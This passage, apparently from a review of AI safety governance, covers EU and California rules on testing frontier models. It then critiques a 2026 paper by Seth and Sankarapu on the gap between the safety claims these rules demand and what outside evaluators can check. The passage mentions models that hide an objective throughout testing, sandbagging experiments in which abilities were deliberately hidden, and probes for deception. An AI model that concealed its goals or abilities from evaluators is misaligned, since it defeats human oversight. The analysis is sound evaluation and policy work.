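Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also assess those risks more generally, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or what result would be unacceptable.

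Companies may follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Besides red-teaming, its safety and security chapter covers risk modelling, estimates of probability and severity, expert interviews, forecasts, trials of human uplift, tests on models with planted flaws, and monitoring after release. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. A company that followed the Code closely would collect nearly every kind of evidence that a safety case needs, but it would still have to decide how to combine that evidence and how much risk to accept.

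California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure rather than compulsory audits. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of new models, state how far outside evaluators took part, and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party checks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

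Disclosure makes a claim easier to examine but does not show that it is true. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, calls governance "an assurance layer, not a behavioral safety score".

### Required assurance and available tests

A law can require a claim that nobody can check. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares 21 governance instruments with the tests available to outside evaluators. Seventeen are laws, treaties and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are an older OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, the vetoed California bill, and companies' voluntary frameworks.

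For each instrument, they judged how much access to a model its accepted evidence requires, on a five-level scale from observing outputs and reading documents to inspecting the model's internals. They then judged how much access evaluators such as UK AISI and METR could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the "audit gap". They rated an instrument green if there was no gap, amber if controlled access to models could close it, and red if closing it would require access that evaluators do not yet have at scale.

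Of the seven instruments that Seth and Sankarapu discuss in detail, they rate SB 53 red, Singapore's testing framework between green and amber, and the other five, including Article 55, amber. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many claims, such as that a model's bias is within limits or that it has a certain ability. But they object to using these tests to claim that something hidden is absent, because a model that conceals an objective throughout its tests leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective.

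That logic is sound, but the ratings are less well supported. Article 55 does not mention hidden objectives, and a company can comply with it by testing, documenting and reducing risks. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, so the size of the gap depends on what they think each law presupposes. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal texts. Their summary table lists outputs and documents as the evidence SB 53 assumes, but their diagram places the law's claims about catastrophic abilities at the level of a model's internals. They also write that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's civil penalties, although the new law has its own penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

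The CB-2 decision falls between the claims they consider easy to verify and those they consider impossible. It concerns an ability, which testers can try to draw out. In the sandbagging experiments, further training always restored the abilities that the red team had hidden. Nobody has a comparable way to draw out a hidden objective, so a claim that a model's abilities are limited should be easier to support than a claim about its objectives.

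Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers add evidence from inside the model to their tests of behaviour. In a voluntary pilot, an outside verifier would reproduce three results in a secure computing environment where the model's weights stay sealed:

- A linear probe predicts from the model's activations when a safety behaviour, such as refusing a request about weapons, should apply.
- An experiment that alters parts of the model's internal activity identifies which parts the behaviour depends on.
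- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the training produced the behaviour.

The verifier would set minimum scores in advance and publish the outcome either way. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small versions of the second experiment are practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models, which are the ones the thresholds are about.

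They require an AUC of at least 0.95 from the probe and cite a study in which deception probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. The methods researchers tried on Qwen3.5-27B fell far short of that, so a probe that works on one kind of deception would need a separate positive control for each new use.

Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that improved tests and safety cases already give usable estimates of risk, as they do in aviation. They reply that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, while nobody has a comparable list of the ways advanced AI can fail. Another is that developers can instead restrict what a model is able to do, so that it causes little harm even if it behaves badly. They consider this a useful addition but say it doesn't show whether the model itself is safe.

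Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously the objection that their proposal would replace one weak kind of assurance with another that only looks more scientific. They answer that three results that agree are harder to fake or misread than one. But all three come from the same model and use the developer's own code, so they could also fail together. If the pilot can't produce reliable evidence, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims that developers must support rather than accept weaker evidence for the same claims.
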